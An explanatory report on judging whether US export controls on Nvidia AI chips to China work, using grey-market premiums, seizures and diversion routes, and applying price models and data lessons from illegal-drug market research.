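# Measuring whether AI chip export controls work: black market prices, seizures and diversion routes

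## The chip controls and the grey market

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as limiting China's ability to develop advanced weapons with the help of large AI systems. The chips still reach China. Dealers there sell them at a markup, authorities seize some shipments on the way, and investigators have traced others through third countries. People on both sides of the policy debate cite these prices, seizures and routes as evidence of whether the controls work. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the chips themselves and who trades them.

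### Chips, servers and sellers

An AI accelerator is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. This section mainly concerns graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), GPUs began as chips for 3D images in video games, and their capacity to process large volumes of data later made them the essential tool for AI. Dealers and prosecutors refer to them by model. The oldest relevant model is the A100, followed by the H100 and H200, then the Blackwell generation (such as the B200) and most recently Rubin.

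Data centres mostly buy accelerators in servers of eight. Fast links let the eight chips in a server work on one job, and a network connects servers into a cluster. Dealers also sell single cards that plug into an ordinary server. A quoted price is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chip model and whether the price is for one card or a whole server.

Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, which they sell to end users or to distributors and brokers. Cloud companies buy servers in bulk and rent out time on them. Some buyers use more than one type of supplier. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly bought from both Nvidia and the server maker Aivres.

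Nvidia is often one or two sales removed from the place where a chip ends up. Each handover gives someone a chance to divert the chip, meaning to redirect it from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. Nvidia staff do inspect some sites. Epoch AI cites a broker calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection, which implies that smaller orders do not.

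### Two governments restrict the trade

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten its chip export limits several times, and since 2025 the Chinese government has added limits of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers the US changes up to September 2025. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is the basis for allowing H200 exports. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the situation in November 2026.

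| Date | Government | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips, including the A100 and H100 | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | US | Wider technical limits; licence requirement extends to 43 more countries | CSET |
| April 2025 | US | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Epoch AI |
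| July–August 2025 | US | Reversal on the H20, then approval of sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Congressional Research Service |
| After July 2025 | China | Security objections to the H20, and curbs on its import | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | US | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with a 25% share of sales for the government | China Money Network |
| July–November 2026 | China | Entry for limited numbers of H200s, but no approval for large imports | AsiaOne |

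For the first three years, the US set thresholds and Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. The 2022 thresholds applied to a chip's processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed threshold and added one for performance density, which is roughly computing performance per square millimetre of silicon. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, a combination better suited to running models than to training them.

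In 2026 the United States began allowing exports to China of a far more powerful chip, the H200, under certain conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity of the same product that the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the government collects the 25% charge as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the cap could allow exports of 787,000 to one million H200s. Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

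Chips that the US licenses for export to China also need Beijing's approval to enter the country. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but in early March Nvidia halted production for them while it waited for that approval. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin 2026). By then Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal. In August, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon 2026) cited a Financial Times report that each company had received 10,000 chips.

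Ten thousand chips is a small part of what Washington had licensed. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. If that figure and Kessler's are both right, nearly all of the stock arrived within four months. That stock has almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

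US controls are not the only cause of scarcity in China. A Reuters source said that at the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market were asking about three times as much for an eight-chip H200 server as a year earlier. Over that year BIS had relaxed the controls, moving from a presumption of denial to granting licences, so the price alone would have been a misleading measure of how strict they were. Rising demand and Beijing's reluctance are likelier explanations for the increase, though one source's figure is not enough to show how much each contributed.

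### Open resale, hidden export

The grey market is the open resale in China of chips that someone exported in breach of US rules. The press more often calls it a "black market", but that term is inaccurate for the Chinese side of the trade, because Chinese law does not forbid the resale. US rules do cover it, because BIS regulates transfers within a country as well as exports. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for resale inside China, even of the H200. In practice, though, BIS has had difficulty inspecting even the Chinese buyers it licensed.

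Some people in the trade talk about it openly. For *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, travelled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and other cities and interviewed middlemen, users and repairers. Its reporters concluded that in China "it's just a market". Institutions can be equally open. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University published a procurement result that named the supplier and price of two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The notice is not proof of smuggling, because it did not confirm delivery or give the cards' origin, and some H200s now enter China legally.

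Outsiders can learn more about the dealers than about the smugglers or the largest users. Dealers want customers, so they advertise and quote prices to strangers, including journalists. Epoch AI recounts that in 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. People who get chips out of the United States or through a third country risk prosecution, so they have strong reason to keep quiet. Among the largest users, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not answer Reuters' questions about the H200.

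Price evidence therefore leans towards dealers' asking prices for small lots. There is little evidence of what large companies pay when they arrange their own imports, or of smugglers' margins. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, with a 90% range of 57% to 96%, but this is an informed guess based on known cases, and schemes without middlemen are the least likely to be discovered. Dealers, who once had only American law to worry about, might also talk less freely if Beijing began to enforce its own import curbs against resellers.

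### What it would mean for the controls to work

The bite of a control is how far it leaves its target with less usable computing power, or makes that power arrive later or cost more, than if there were no control. Bite is hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so every claim about it includes an estimate of that.

If Washington had scrapped its licence requirement for the H200 in late 2026, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would still have needed Beijing's permission to move. This suggests that the American control on this model had very little effect at that point, whatever dealers were charging. Beijing's restrictions probably stem partly from the American controls, since Washington had already cut off supplies more than once, and partly from China's goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry, set as early as 2014, long before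 the chip controls. Price and seizure data can't separate these influences, so it is unclear whether the Chinese controls would exist without the American ones. Blackwell servers are a simpler case because the American ban leaves no legal route for Beijing to block.

Bite also has four components, and one can change without the others. One is the landed quantity, the number of chips that reach the forbidden destination. Judging whether it has fallen requires an estimate of what China would otherwise have bought. The two million H200s on order in January 2026 give a rough estimate, though it may well be inflated, because buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. A lower landed quantity also need not mean that Chinese developers have less computing power, because they can rent time on chips in other countries (remote access). Washington issued a rule on this practice in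 November 2026.

Export controls can raise the cost of chips without reducing the quantity bought. A rich buyer who wants a thousand chips may pay the premium (the grey-market price divided by the price of the same product where it is legally sold) and still get all thousand. The control then moves money from the buyer to smugglers, with little effect on the buyer's computing power unless the budget runs out. Poorer buyers, such as university laboratories, may stop buying altogether. The average price would not be enough to tell whether buyers had paid the premium or dropped out.

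Delay is easy to overlook because the chips eventually arrive. Nvidia released the H200 in 2024, and the first sizeable legal deliveries to China came in August 2026. The Institute for Progress reports that the computing power behind leading AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a cluster large enough for a leading model when the chip came out would, two years later, supply only about one twenty-fifth of the computing power a leading model needs. A count of chips landed by the end of 2026 would give chips that arrived late the same weight as chips that arrived on time.

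The remaining component is usable computing power, which may fall well short of what the chips in a country could supply on paper. In an extreme case, Hong Kong cannot power the H200s it holds, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. They therefore contribute nothing to Chinese AI, although Kessler's tally of chips in "mainland China and Hong Kong" would now include them. Smuggled chips have milder problems, such as the lack of Nvidia's warranty and technical support. Many of the sellers in the Wall Street Journal's 2024 reporting had only dozens of chips to offer, and a buyer who collects chips from several dealers may end up with a mixture of models that work poorly together on one large job.

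It is unclear how severe these handicaps are. Gamers Nexus met independent repairers who salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. The technology publication The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model using thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched". If the report is right, at least one developer overcame the difficulty of assembling chips in bulk.

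To add up different chip models, analysts generally use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) a chip can perform per second. By this measure, 400 of the older A100s equal 126 H100e, so each A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100.

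Prices per H100e also show how a control can raise costs without any smuggling. Chinese companies legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement. Epoch AI puts their combined power at about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $80,000 per H100e. The H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic, was reportedly on offer to Chinese buyers in early 2026 at about $27,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the penalty because the H100e counts 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory. The H20 has fast memory, which makes it worth more than its 8-bit score suggests to a company that mainly runs finished models.

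## How a black market price forms

Much of what economists know about the price of smuggled goods comes from research on illegal drugs. A common starting point is Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's 1986 article "Risks and Prices", whose argument Caulkins and Reuter (2010) restate in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*. The argument is that dealers want to make money, so they pass on to their customers whatever costs the police impose on them. These costs include goods lost to seizures and the risk of prison. Dealers expect extra pay for that risk, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers who do similar work in safer places.

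### The price that covers a smuggler's costs

Suppose a smuggler buys a server at its legal price W and spends c on handling, which covers freight, middlemen and concealment. Authorities seize a share s of all servers on the way. Each server shipped also carries an expected penalty f, meaning the cost of fines and prison terms multiplied by the chance of incurring them. The smuggler breaks even at the price

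P = (W + c + f) / (1 − s)

The division is needed because sales of the servers that arrive must also cover the cost of those that don't. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, if police seize a third of all drugs, traffickers must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches users.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, derive almost the same expression for a competitive market, where rivals undercut anyone who charges more than cost. They use a single probability for losing the goods and for being punished. For chips it makes sense to separate the two, because prosecutors may charge a smuggler long after the servers arrive. They also use a separate term for what sellers spend on avoiding detection, which is included in c here. When penalties rise, sellers spend more on avoidance, which lowers their chance of being caught. Tougher enforcement could therefore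 raise the price while seizures stay flat or fall.

Suppose W is $550,000, c is $30,000, f is $40,000 and s is 5%. The three costs add up to $620,000, and dividing by 0.95 gives a price of about $653,000, a premium of 1.19. Of the $103,000 markup, $40,000 pays for legal risk, $30,000 for handling and about $33,000 for replacing seized servers.

A seizure rate of only 5% matters this much because a server is expensive before anyone smuggles it, and a smuggler who loses one has to pay the full legal price again to replace it. Cocaine is much cheaper at its source. Caulkins and Reuter note that a gram selling for over $100 on the streets of Chicago leaves Colombia at a cost of barely $1, so a trafficker can replace a load lost early in the journey for very little.

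Reported premiums are often far above 1.19. In mid-2025 the Taiwanese technology outlet DigiTimes reported a 50% markup on eight-chip B200 servers. In November 2026 *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found B300 servers on offer at five to six times US prices. The table shows how high the expected penalty or the seizure rate would have to be to produce such premiums, with everything else as in the example.

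| Premium | Price in China | Expected penalty per server needed (5% seized) | Seizure rate needed ($40,000 penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | $653,000 | $40,000 | 5% |
| 1.5 | $825,000 | $204,000 | 25% |
| 2 | $1,100,000 | $465,000 | 44% |
| 5 | $2,750,000 | $2,033,000 | 77% |

Risk costs could plausibly explain a premium of 1.5, but hardly one of 5, which would require someone smuggling a hundred servers to expect about $200 million in penalties. With a one in ten chance of conviction, the sentence would have to be as bad as losing $2 billion. Most of a premium that large is more likely to be scarcity rent, the part of a price that sellers can charge only because buyers want more than is available.

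Such a rent normally shrinks as newcomers enter the trade and undercut the incumbents. Caulkins and Reuter argue that this can take time in drug markets, because high-level smuggling depends on contacts and know-how that people mostly pick up from existing smugglers. When demand grows faster than the number of people able to supply it, the gap keeps widening. Something similar may have happened with chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, Taiwan and Malaysia opened investigations, and the re-export routes traders had relied on dried up.

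The size of smugglers' profits does not show whether a premium is risk pay or rent. In Caulkins and Reuter's stylised example, dealers face a 50% chance of a prison term that they would accept only for $500,000, so each earns an extra $250,000. The half who avoid prison keep the money and appear to be making enormous profits, although the price contains no rent.

The distinction helps show how tightly export controls limit supply. If a premium consists of risk pay, additional buyers can get servers at roughly the same price, but if it is mostly rent, they only bid up the price of a limited number of servers.

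The model also assumes that sellers know their risks and act on them. US cocaine and heroin prices fell for a long time while enforcement grew tougher, which is hard to reconcile with *Risks and Prices*. *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (2003) explores whether this is partly because dealers respond to risk less than the simplest models predict. Caulkins and Reuter think the model still holds on average in the long run, but that adjustment may be slow. Drug dealers almost never lose money in an accounting sense, so a dealer whose profits no longer make up for the risk of prison may take years to notice and quit. A chip smuggler could be just as slow, in which case today's price would reflect the risks of a year or two ago.

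### Price and quantity

Suppose the grey-market price of a server doubles. The effect on imports depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, which Caulkins and Reuter (1996), in *The Meaning and Utility of Drug Prices*, define as the percentage by which consumption changes when the price moves by 1%. Because people buy less at higher prices, the figure is negative, and e below stands for its size without the minus sign. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the quantity bought is

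Q = A × P^(−e)

where A stands for everything other than price that affects how much people buy, such as their budgets and the alternatives open to them. When both price and A change, the ratio of the new quantity to the old one is

Q₂/Q₁ = (A₂/A₁) × (P₂/P₁)^(−e)

Take an invented market in which buyers import 1,000 servers a year at $1 million each, and let the price rise to $2 million.

| Elasticity (e) | Servers imported, A unchanged | Total spending | Servers imported, A doubled | Total spending |
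|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 871 | $1.7 billion | 1,741 | $3.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 707 | $1.4 billion | 1,414 | $2.8 billion |
| 1 | 500 | $1.0 billion | 1,000 | $2.0 billion |
| 2 | 250 | $0.5 billion | 500 | $1.0 billion |

If A stays the same, imports fall in every row, by between 13% and 75%. If A doubles, they may rise by 74%, stay level or halve. An analyst who knows only that the price has doubled can't tell which of these outcomes occurred.

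A price rises when supply shrinks and also when demand grows, but imports fall in the first case and rise in the second. Both can happen at once. Economists call the difficulty of separating these causes the identification problem. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, which summarises Financial Times interviews with Chinese traders, attributes a doubling of B300 prices over six months to a US crackdown and to strong demand from Chinese companies. That may well be right, but the price rise alone is not enough to work out how much each contributed or whether more servers were arriving than before. The word "demand" in such reports can also be ambiguous. Caulkins and Reuter complained in 1996 that drug researchers often wrote "demand" when they meant consumption. A dealer who speaks of strong demand for B300s may similarly mean many enquiries rather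 than many sales.

US policy can also raise A. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that customers who could not buy servers then turned to renting them inside China, where B300 rents rose by nearly 10% from mid-November. In the United States, B300 rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. The periods do not match exactly, but the contrast makes a worldwide surge in demand an unlikely explanation for the Chinese increase. By taking away a substitute, the rule made the chips already in China more valuable without reducing their number.

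Estimates of elasticity vary widely even for well-studied goods. Caulkins and Reuter's 1996 figures include 0.4 for cigarettes in the short run and 0.75 in the long run. For cocaine, they range from 0.72 to 1.10 in household surveys and from 1.5 to 2.0 among people under arrest. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for drugs at about one half. The cocaine estimates alone would cover most of the table above.

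For AI chips, any figure for demand elasticity is largely a guess. It is probably low for large developers with no good substitute, and higher for university labs, small companies and anyone who can use Chinese chips instead. It probably also grows over time, as it does with cigarettes. 方 cites Reuters reporting that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, so part of the response to 2026 prices may not show up until 2027.

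When demand elasticity is below one, a price rise increases total spending even though buyers get fewer servers. Becker and colleagues note that enforcement then draws more resources into the illegal trade. Growth can also make smuggling safer, because a smuggler's risk depends on enforcement per unit sold. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, so the risk per unit halves. The premium may therefore fall while smuggling grows rapidly.

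### How costs travel down the chain

A server may change hands several times between the smuggler and the final user. Enforcement usually raises costs at one stage, while journalists collect prices at another, so the effect on reported prices depends on how much of the increase sellers pass along.

Caulkins and Reuter illustrate this with heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the US border and $500,000 at retail. If better interdiction raises the border price to $75,000, the retail price rises by about 5% in the additive model, because each dealer passes on only the extra $25,000. In the multiplicative model, the retail price rises by 50%, the same proportion as the border price, because costs along the chain depend on the value of the goods. For instance, valuable drugs tempt employees to steal. US cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the multiplicative model well, but some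 other factor may have lowered prices at every level at the same time, which weakens this evidence. Caulkins and Reuter leave open which model is right.

Comparisons between chip models depend on whether handling costs and penalties rise with the legal price. In the formula above, seizure losses grow with the value of the goods, but c and f are fixed amounts per server. If a new server has a legal price of $1.1 million and the same handling costs and penalties as before, the break-even price is about $1.23 million and the premium falls from 1.19 to 1.12. The lower premium would make smuggling look easier even though the risks had not changed. If handling costs and penalties doubled along with the legal price, the premium would stay at 1.19.

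When the price depends on what buyers will pay for a limited number of servers, a smuggler whose costs rise by $100,000 a server cannot add that to the price, because buyers were already paying as much as they would for that number. The increase instead reduces the scarcity rent, the part of the price above the cost of supplying the server. Enforcement could thus make smuggling much more expensive without moving dealers' prices, at least until the rent runs out or some smugglers give up.

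### Goods out of stock

Buyers willing to pay the market price cannot always buy what they want, though we have assumed so far that they can. Caulkins and Reuter contrast July 2008, when oil reached $147 a barrel but motorists could still buy petrol, with the 1973 embargo, when they sometimes could not.

方 reports a quoted price of $3 million for a B300 server in China, but also that resellers in Shenzhen say the model has long been out of stock. A quote for a product that no one can deliver is not a market price in the usual sense. Buyers who need something immediately turn to the H200, H100 or A100, which probably raises the prices of those older models. If B300s disappear from the market, the average price of servers sold may fall when the shortage is at its worst, because only cheaper models are left.

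Becker and colleagues distinguish the money price of an illegal good from its full price, which also includes the inconvenience and legal risk of getting it. When a Chinese company waits months for its servers, the wait adds to the full price, but the premium doesn't include it.

### Paying for future scarcity

People who buy drugs use them up within days. A server can run for years, so its price today depends on how scarce its owner expects computing power to be in later years. In the simplest version, the price equals the sum of the rents that the server will earn, with later rents counting for less because of interest:

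P = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + ...

Suppose a server earns $400,000 a year in rent after running costs for three years and is then worthless. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth about $995,000. If buyers start to expect tighter enforcement to double this income from the second year, the server's value rises immediately to $1.63 million, even though no route has closed and no fewer servers are arriving. If they expect Washington to relax the ban and the income to halve from the second year, the value falls to about $680,000. Buyers have some reason to expect a relaxation. 方 notes that President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two to three years, once newer hardware is out.

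*Elephants* (Kremer and Morcom, 1996) works out how storage affects the ivory market. If people expect ivory to become scarce, its price rises today, which encourages poachers to kill more elephants now. Dealers hold stocks only while they expect the price to rise at least as fast as the interest rate. When governments banned the ivory trade and cracked down on poaching, the price of tusks fell, which surprised most economists. Kremer and Morcom argue that better protection would let herds recover and make ivory less scarce in future. The ban also reduced demand, however, so the episode is not a clean test of their explanation.

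Chips differ in two ways. Tougher enforcement does not increase their future supply, so it should make buyers expect greater scarcity. Stored chips also become obsolete, which makes hoarding less attractive. But Chinese companies that expect a crackdown still have reason to buy early, so the premium and the number of chips reaching China may both rise in the months before it.

Expected scarcity may help explain why five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price, as Tom's Hardware reported, even though computing equipment normally loses value with age. Rents partly show whether chips are also scarce now, because a tenant pays only for current use. According to the same report, rents in China used to be lower than in the United States because smuggled chips were plentiful, but they now match or exceed US rents. At least part of the shortage therefore already exists.

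### Low, high and rising premiums

A premium near 1.2 suggests that smugglers face small risks, or charge little for them, and that a buyer can get one more server without much extra cost. It is weak evidence of how many servers arrive. Smuggling may be easy and large in scale, or buyers may want few smuggled servers because they can rent computing power abroad or use Chinese chips. To tell which, an analyst would need to know whether dealers can fill orders for hundreds of servers at the quoted price, and how much computing power Chinese companies rent elsewhere. If large orders go through easily, the control probably does little to restrict the supply of that model.

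A premium of 5 shows that some buyers will pay five times the legal price for a server and cannot get one for less. With the demand curve above, the control would reduce purchases by 28% if elasticity were 0.2, by 55% if it were 0.5 and by 96% if it were 2. These figures assume that Nvidia could have supplied every Chinese order at the legal price and that Beijing would have let the servers in, so they probably overstate the effect. Records of how purchases by buyers of different sizes changed with price would narrow the range of elasticities. Smugglers' accounts, where court cases make them public, could show how much of the premium covers costs and how much is rent.

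A rising premium is the hardest to interpret, because enforcement, demand and expectations can all cause it. Timing and rental prices help distinguish these causes. If the price jumps within weeks of a major arrest while rents outside China stay flat, reduced supply is the likelier cause. If rents rise everywhere, the cause is probably worldwide demand for computing, and smugglers may be bringing in more servers. If purchase prices in China rise while rents there stay flat, buyers probably expect a shortage, and imports may be rising as they stock up.

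## What drug prices and purity did and did not show

The calculations above assume that servers are all alike, so $1 million always buys the same thing. Researchers who study illegal drugs cannot assume this, because dealers dilute what they sell and buyers rarely know by how much. These researchers have worked out how to compare prices when quality varies, but they still disagree about how far to trust the data, and some policy conclusions they drew from prices did not hold up.

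### Price per pure gram

Drug buyers want the active ingredient, so researchers divide the price by the weight of pure drug. The result, the price per pure gram, is one kind of quality-adjusted price, meaning the price per unit of what the buyer wants. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) gives figures for crack cocaine that undercover police bought in Washington, D.C. The median purchase cost $20 and weighed 0.16 grams, and the median purity was 81%, which gives roughly $154 per pure gram. If a dealer halved the purity and still charged $20 for a bag of the same weight, the price per pure gram would double to about $309, but records of bag prices alone would not show the change.

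Dividing price by measured purity can also mislead, because buyers can't test a bag before paying and so pay for the purity they have learned to expect. For example, 0.2-gram bags that sell for $20 and are usually about 50% pure work out to about $200 per pure gram. If an undercover officer buys one bag at 10% and the next at 80%, the measured prices are $1,000 and $125 per pure gram, although the market has not changed. In 1994 the economist Jonathan Caulkins found that expected purity predicted the prices in Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) records better than measured purity did.

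Arkes, Pacula and colleagues (2008), in *Why the DEA STRIDE Data are Still Useful for Understanding Drug Markets*, build on this idea. They first estimate the usual purity for a purchase of a given size in each city and period, and then use that estimate to explain the price. They keep purchases that turned out to contain almost no drug, because the risk of a worthless bag is part of what buyers face. In simplified form, their price model is

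ln(price) = a + b + c × ln(weight × expected purity)

where a varies by city and b by period. If c is below 1, larger purchases are cheaper per gram. With c at 0.8, for instance, a buyer who takes twice as much pays only 1.74 times as much. The actual discounts are steep. For Washington in 2005, Arkes and colleagues estimate that crack cost $139 per pure gram in purchases of up to one gram, $79 in purchases of one to 15 grams and $50 in larger ones. An analyst who compares small purchases in one year with large ones in the next will therefore see a fall in price that never happened.

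### Prices from undercover purchases

Much American research on drug prices relies on the System to Retrieve Information from Drug Evidence (STRIDE), a database in which the DEA logged drug purchases and seizures starting in the 1970s. It recorded the date, place, weight and purity of each item and, if agents bought it, the price. The DEA kept these records to track evidence and prosecute dealers. STRIDE includes only items sent to a DEA laboratory, and the DEA warns that it is not a representative sample of the drugs available in the United States.

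The purchases are also scarce and uneven. The National Research Council reported that in 1996, 35% of DEA field offices recorded no crack purchases and another 34% recorded fewer than ten. The median crack purchase in New York rose from 3 grams in 1997 to 60 grams in 1998. The Council thought such swings came from changes in police work and had little to do with the market. Because larger purchases cost less per gram, this shift would lower the average price per gram even if no dealer had changed his prices.

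Horowitz (2000), in *Should the DEA's STRIDE Data Be Used for Economic Analyses of Markets*, concluded that the data were of limited use at best. He could test them without knowing the true market price because both the DEA and the city's police bought crack in Washington. If both sets of purchases represented the same market, they should have yielded the same prices after adjusting for weight and purity, but they did not. In the National Research Council's version of the comparison, the DEA estimates were 19% to 155% higher than the police estimates, depending on the year. Between 1991 and 1993 the DEA price fell by 47% and the police price by 9%, so an official could have reported either a collapse or near-stability by choosing one agency's purchases. DEA officials suggested that the police knew the local dealers better and negotiated lower prices.

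Arkes and colleagues replied that the DEA and the police bought at different points in the supply chain. Of the DEA's crack purchases, 72% were above five grams, while 85% of police purchases were one gram or less. Horowitz had compared prices at one gram, which was a large purchase for the police and a very small one for the DEA. When Arkes and colleagues repeated his analysis separately for purchases above and below five grams, the differences between the agencies were no longer statistically significant. The two agencies' price series had a correlation of 0.89 for large purchases and 0.68 for small ones.

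The reply is more convincing for large purchases than for small ones. The DEA made only 217 purchases of five grams or less in the whole period, including nine in 1997, so a test would have detected only very large differences. The National Research Council had also excluded larger purchases, using a ten-gram cut-off, and still found systematic differences.

Arkes and colleagues offered a second kind of evidence, from hospitals. If their prices are informative, a rise should be followed by less drug use. In 16 cities between 1994 and 2002, a $10 increase in the price of a pure gram of heroin was associated with 1.7% fewer heroin cases in emergency rooms the next quarter. The timing was less stable. When they added prices from two quarters earlier, the effect of the previous quarter's price disappeared and the older price became significant instead. Still, higher prices were followed by fewer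 cases, as economists would expect, and emergency room counts don't depend on how police choose whom to buy from.

Even so, Arkes and colleagues advise against using STRIDE to estimate the average price at a particular time, because the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's choices, though they consider it suitable for tracking changes. A chip premium is a ratio of two price levels, so it is closer to the use they warn against. If dealers quote journalists prices a fifth higher than customers pay, the premium will be a fifth too high, but its movements may still be informative as long as the overstatement stays constant.

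### RAND against IDA

In the 1990s two studies used cocaine data to ask which anti-drug programmes gave the best value for money. *Controlling Cocaine* (1994), by Peter Rydell and Susan Everingham of the think tank RAND, modelled enforcement as raising the cost of supplying cocaine and thus its price, and treatment of heavy users as reducing consumption directly. It estimated that a reduction equal to 1% of a year's consumption, spread over 15 years, would take an extra $34 million for treatment, $246 million for domestic enforcement, $366 million for interdiction (stopping shipments on their way) or $783 million for control in the producing countries.

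Three years later Crane, Rivolo and Comfort of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, compared a cocaine price index with a record of interdiction operations over the same years. They estimated that a 1% reduction through interdiction near the source cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The two studies' estimates differed at least tenfold, and politicians used both. According to the National Academies, the White House drug director cited RAND to Congress in 1995 in support of treatment. The following year the chairman of the same subcommittee held a hearing on the IDA study and attacked the administration for cutting interdiction.

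The White House drug office asked the National Research Council to assess both studies. The council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) concluded that neither study's findings were credible enough to be a basis for national drug policy. Researchers had already questioned both studies' models of the drug market and doubted that even sophisticated methods could make up for the poor data.

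*Enforcement or Treatment?* (1996), a journal article on the RAND model, had called the advantage of treatment "very robust" after sensitivity analyses. Such analyses vary the numbers in a model, so they can show that a result does not depend on one doubtful estimate. They are less useful for testing whether the model describes the market correctly. The IDA study raises a different problem, which also affects claims about chips. Prices move for many reasons, so a rise after an interdiction operation may not have been caused by it.

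The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) later prepared a technical report on drug prices for the White House drug office, using software that Pacula and Arkes, then at RAND, had supplied for the expected-purity method.

### Announcing a price rise

Even with better methods, it was still unclear how soon officials could call a price rise a success. The White House drug office announced rises in cocaine prices in 2005 and again in 2007.

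Arkes and colleagues estimated that the price per pure gram of powder cocaine in Washington rose by 20% between 2004 and 2005, from $122 to $146, in purchases of up to two grams. It fell by 5% to 16% in all three classes of larger purchase. A shortage that began abroad should have reached wholesale buyers first. These yearly estimates for one city can't refute a national claim, but they don't seem to fit that pattern. Moves of this size were also common. The retail price in Washington rose by 32% between 1999 and 2000 and had returned to its 1999 level by 2004.

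### Falling prices, rising enforcement

The long fall in drug prices is hard to square with *Risks and Prices*. The retail price of powder cocaine in Washington fell 73%, from $536 per pure gram in 1981 to $146 in 2005. Caulkins and Reuter write that a dealer's risk of prison rose fivefold or more over roughly the same decades.

Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, even at the level of the trade that police target. The studies were few and all had serious problems, so the finding mostly reflects a lack of good evidence and does not prove that enforcement has no effect. Analysts of chip controls also need the review's distinction between prohibition and additional enforcement. Prohibition itself keeps drug prices far above what a legal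 market would charge, while additional enforcement seems to make little difference.

If the chip premium stayed the same after a wave of arrests, the arrests may have achieved little, but the ban could still be keeping many chips out of China. An unchanged premium would be a reason to doubt the value of more enforcement, but only weak evidence that the ban isn't working.

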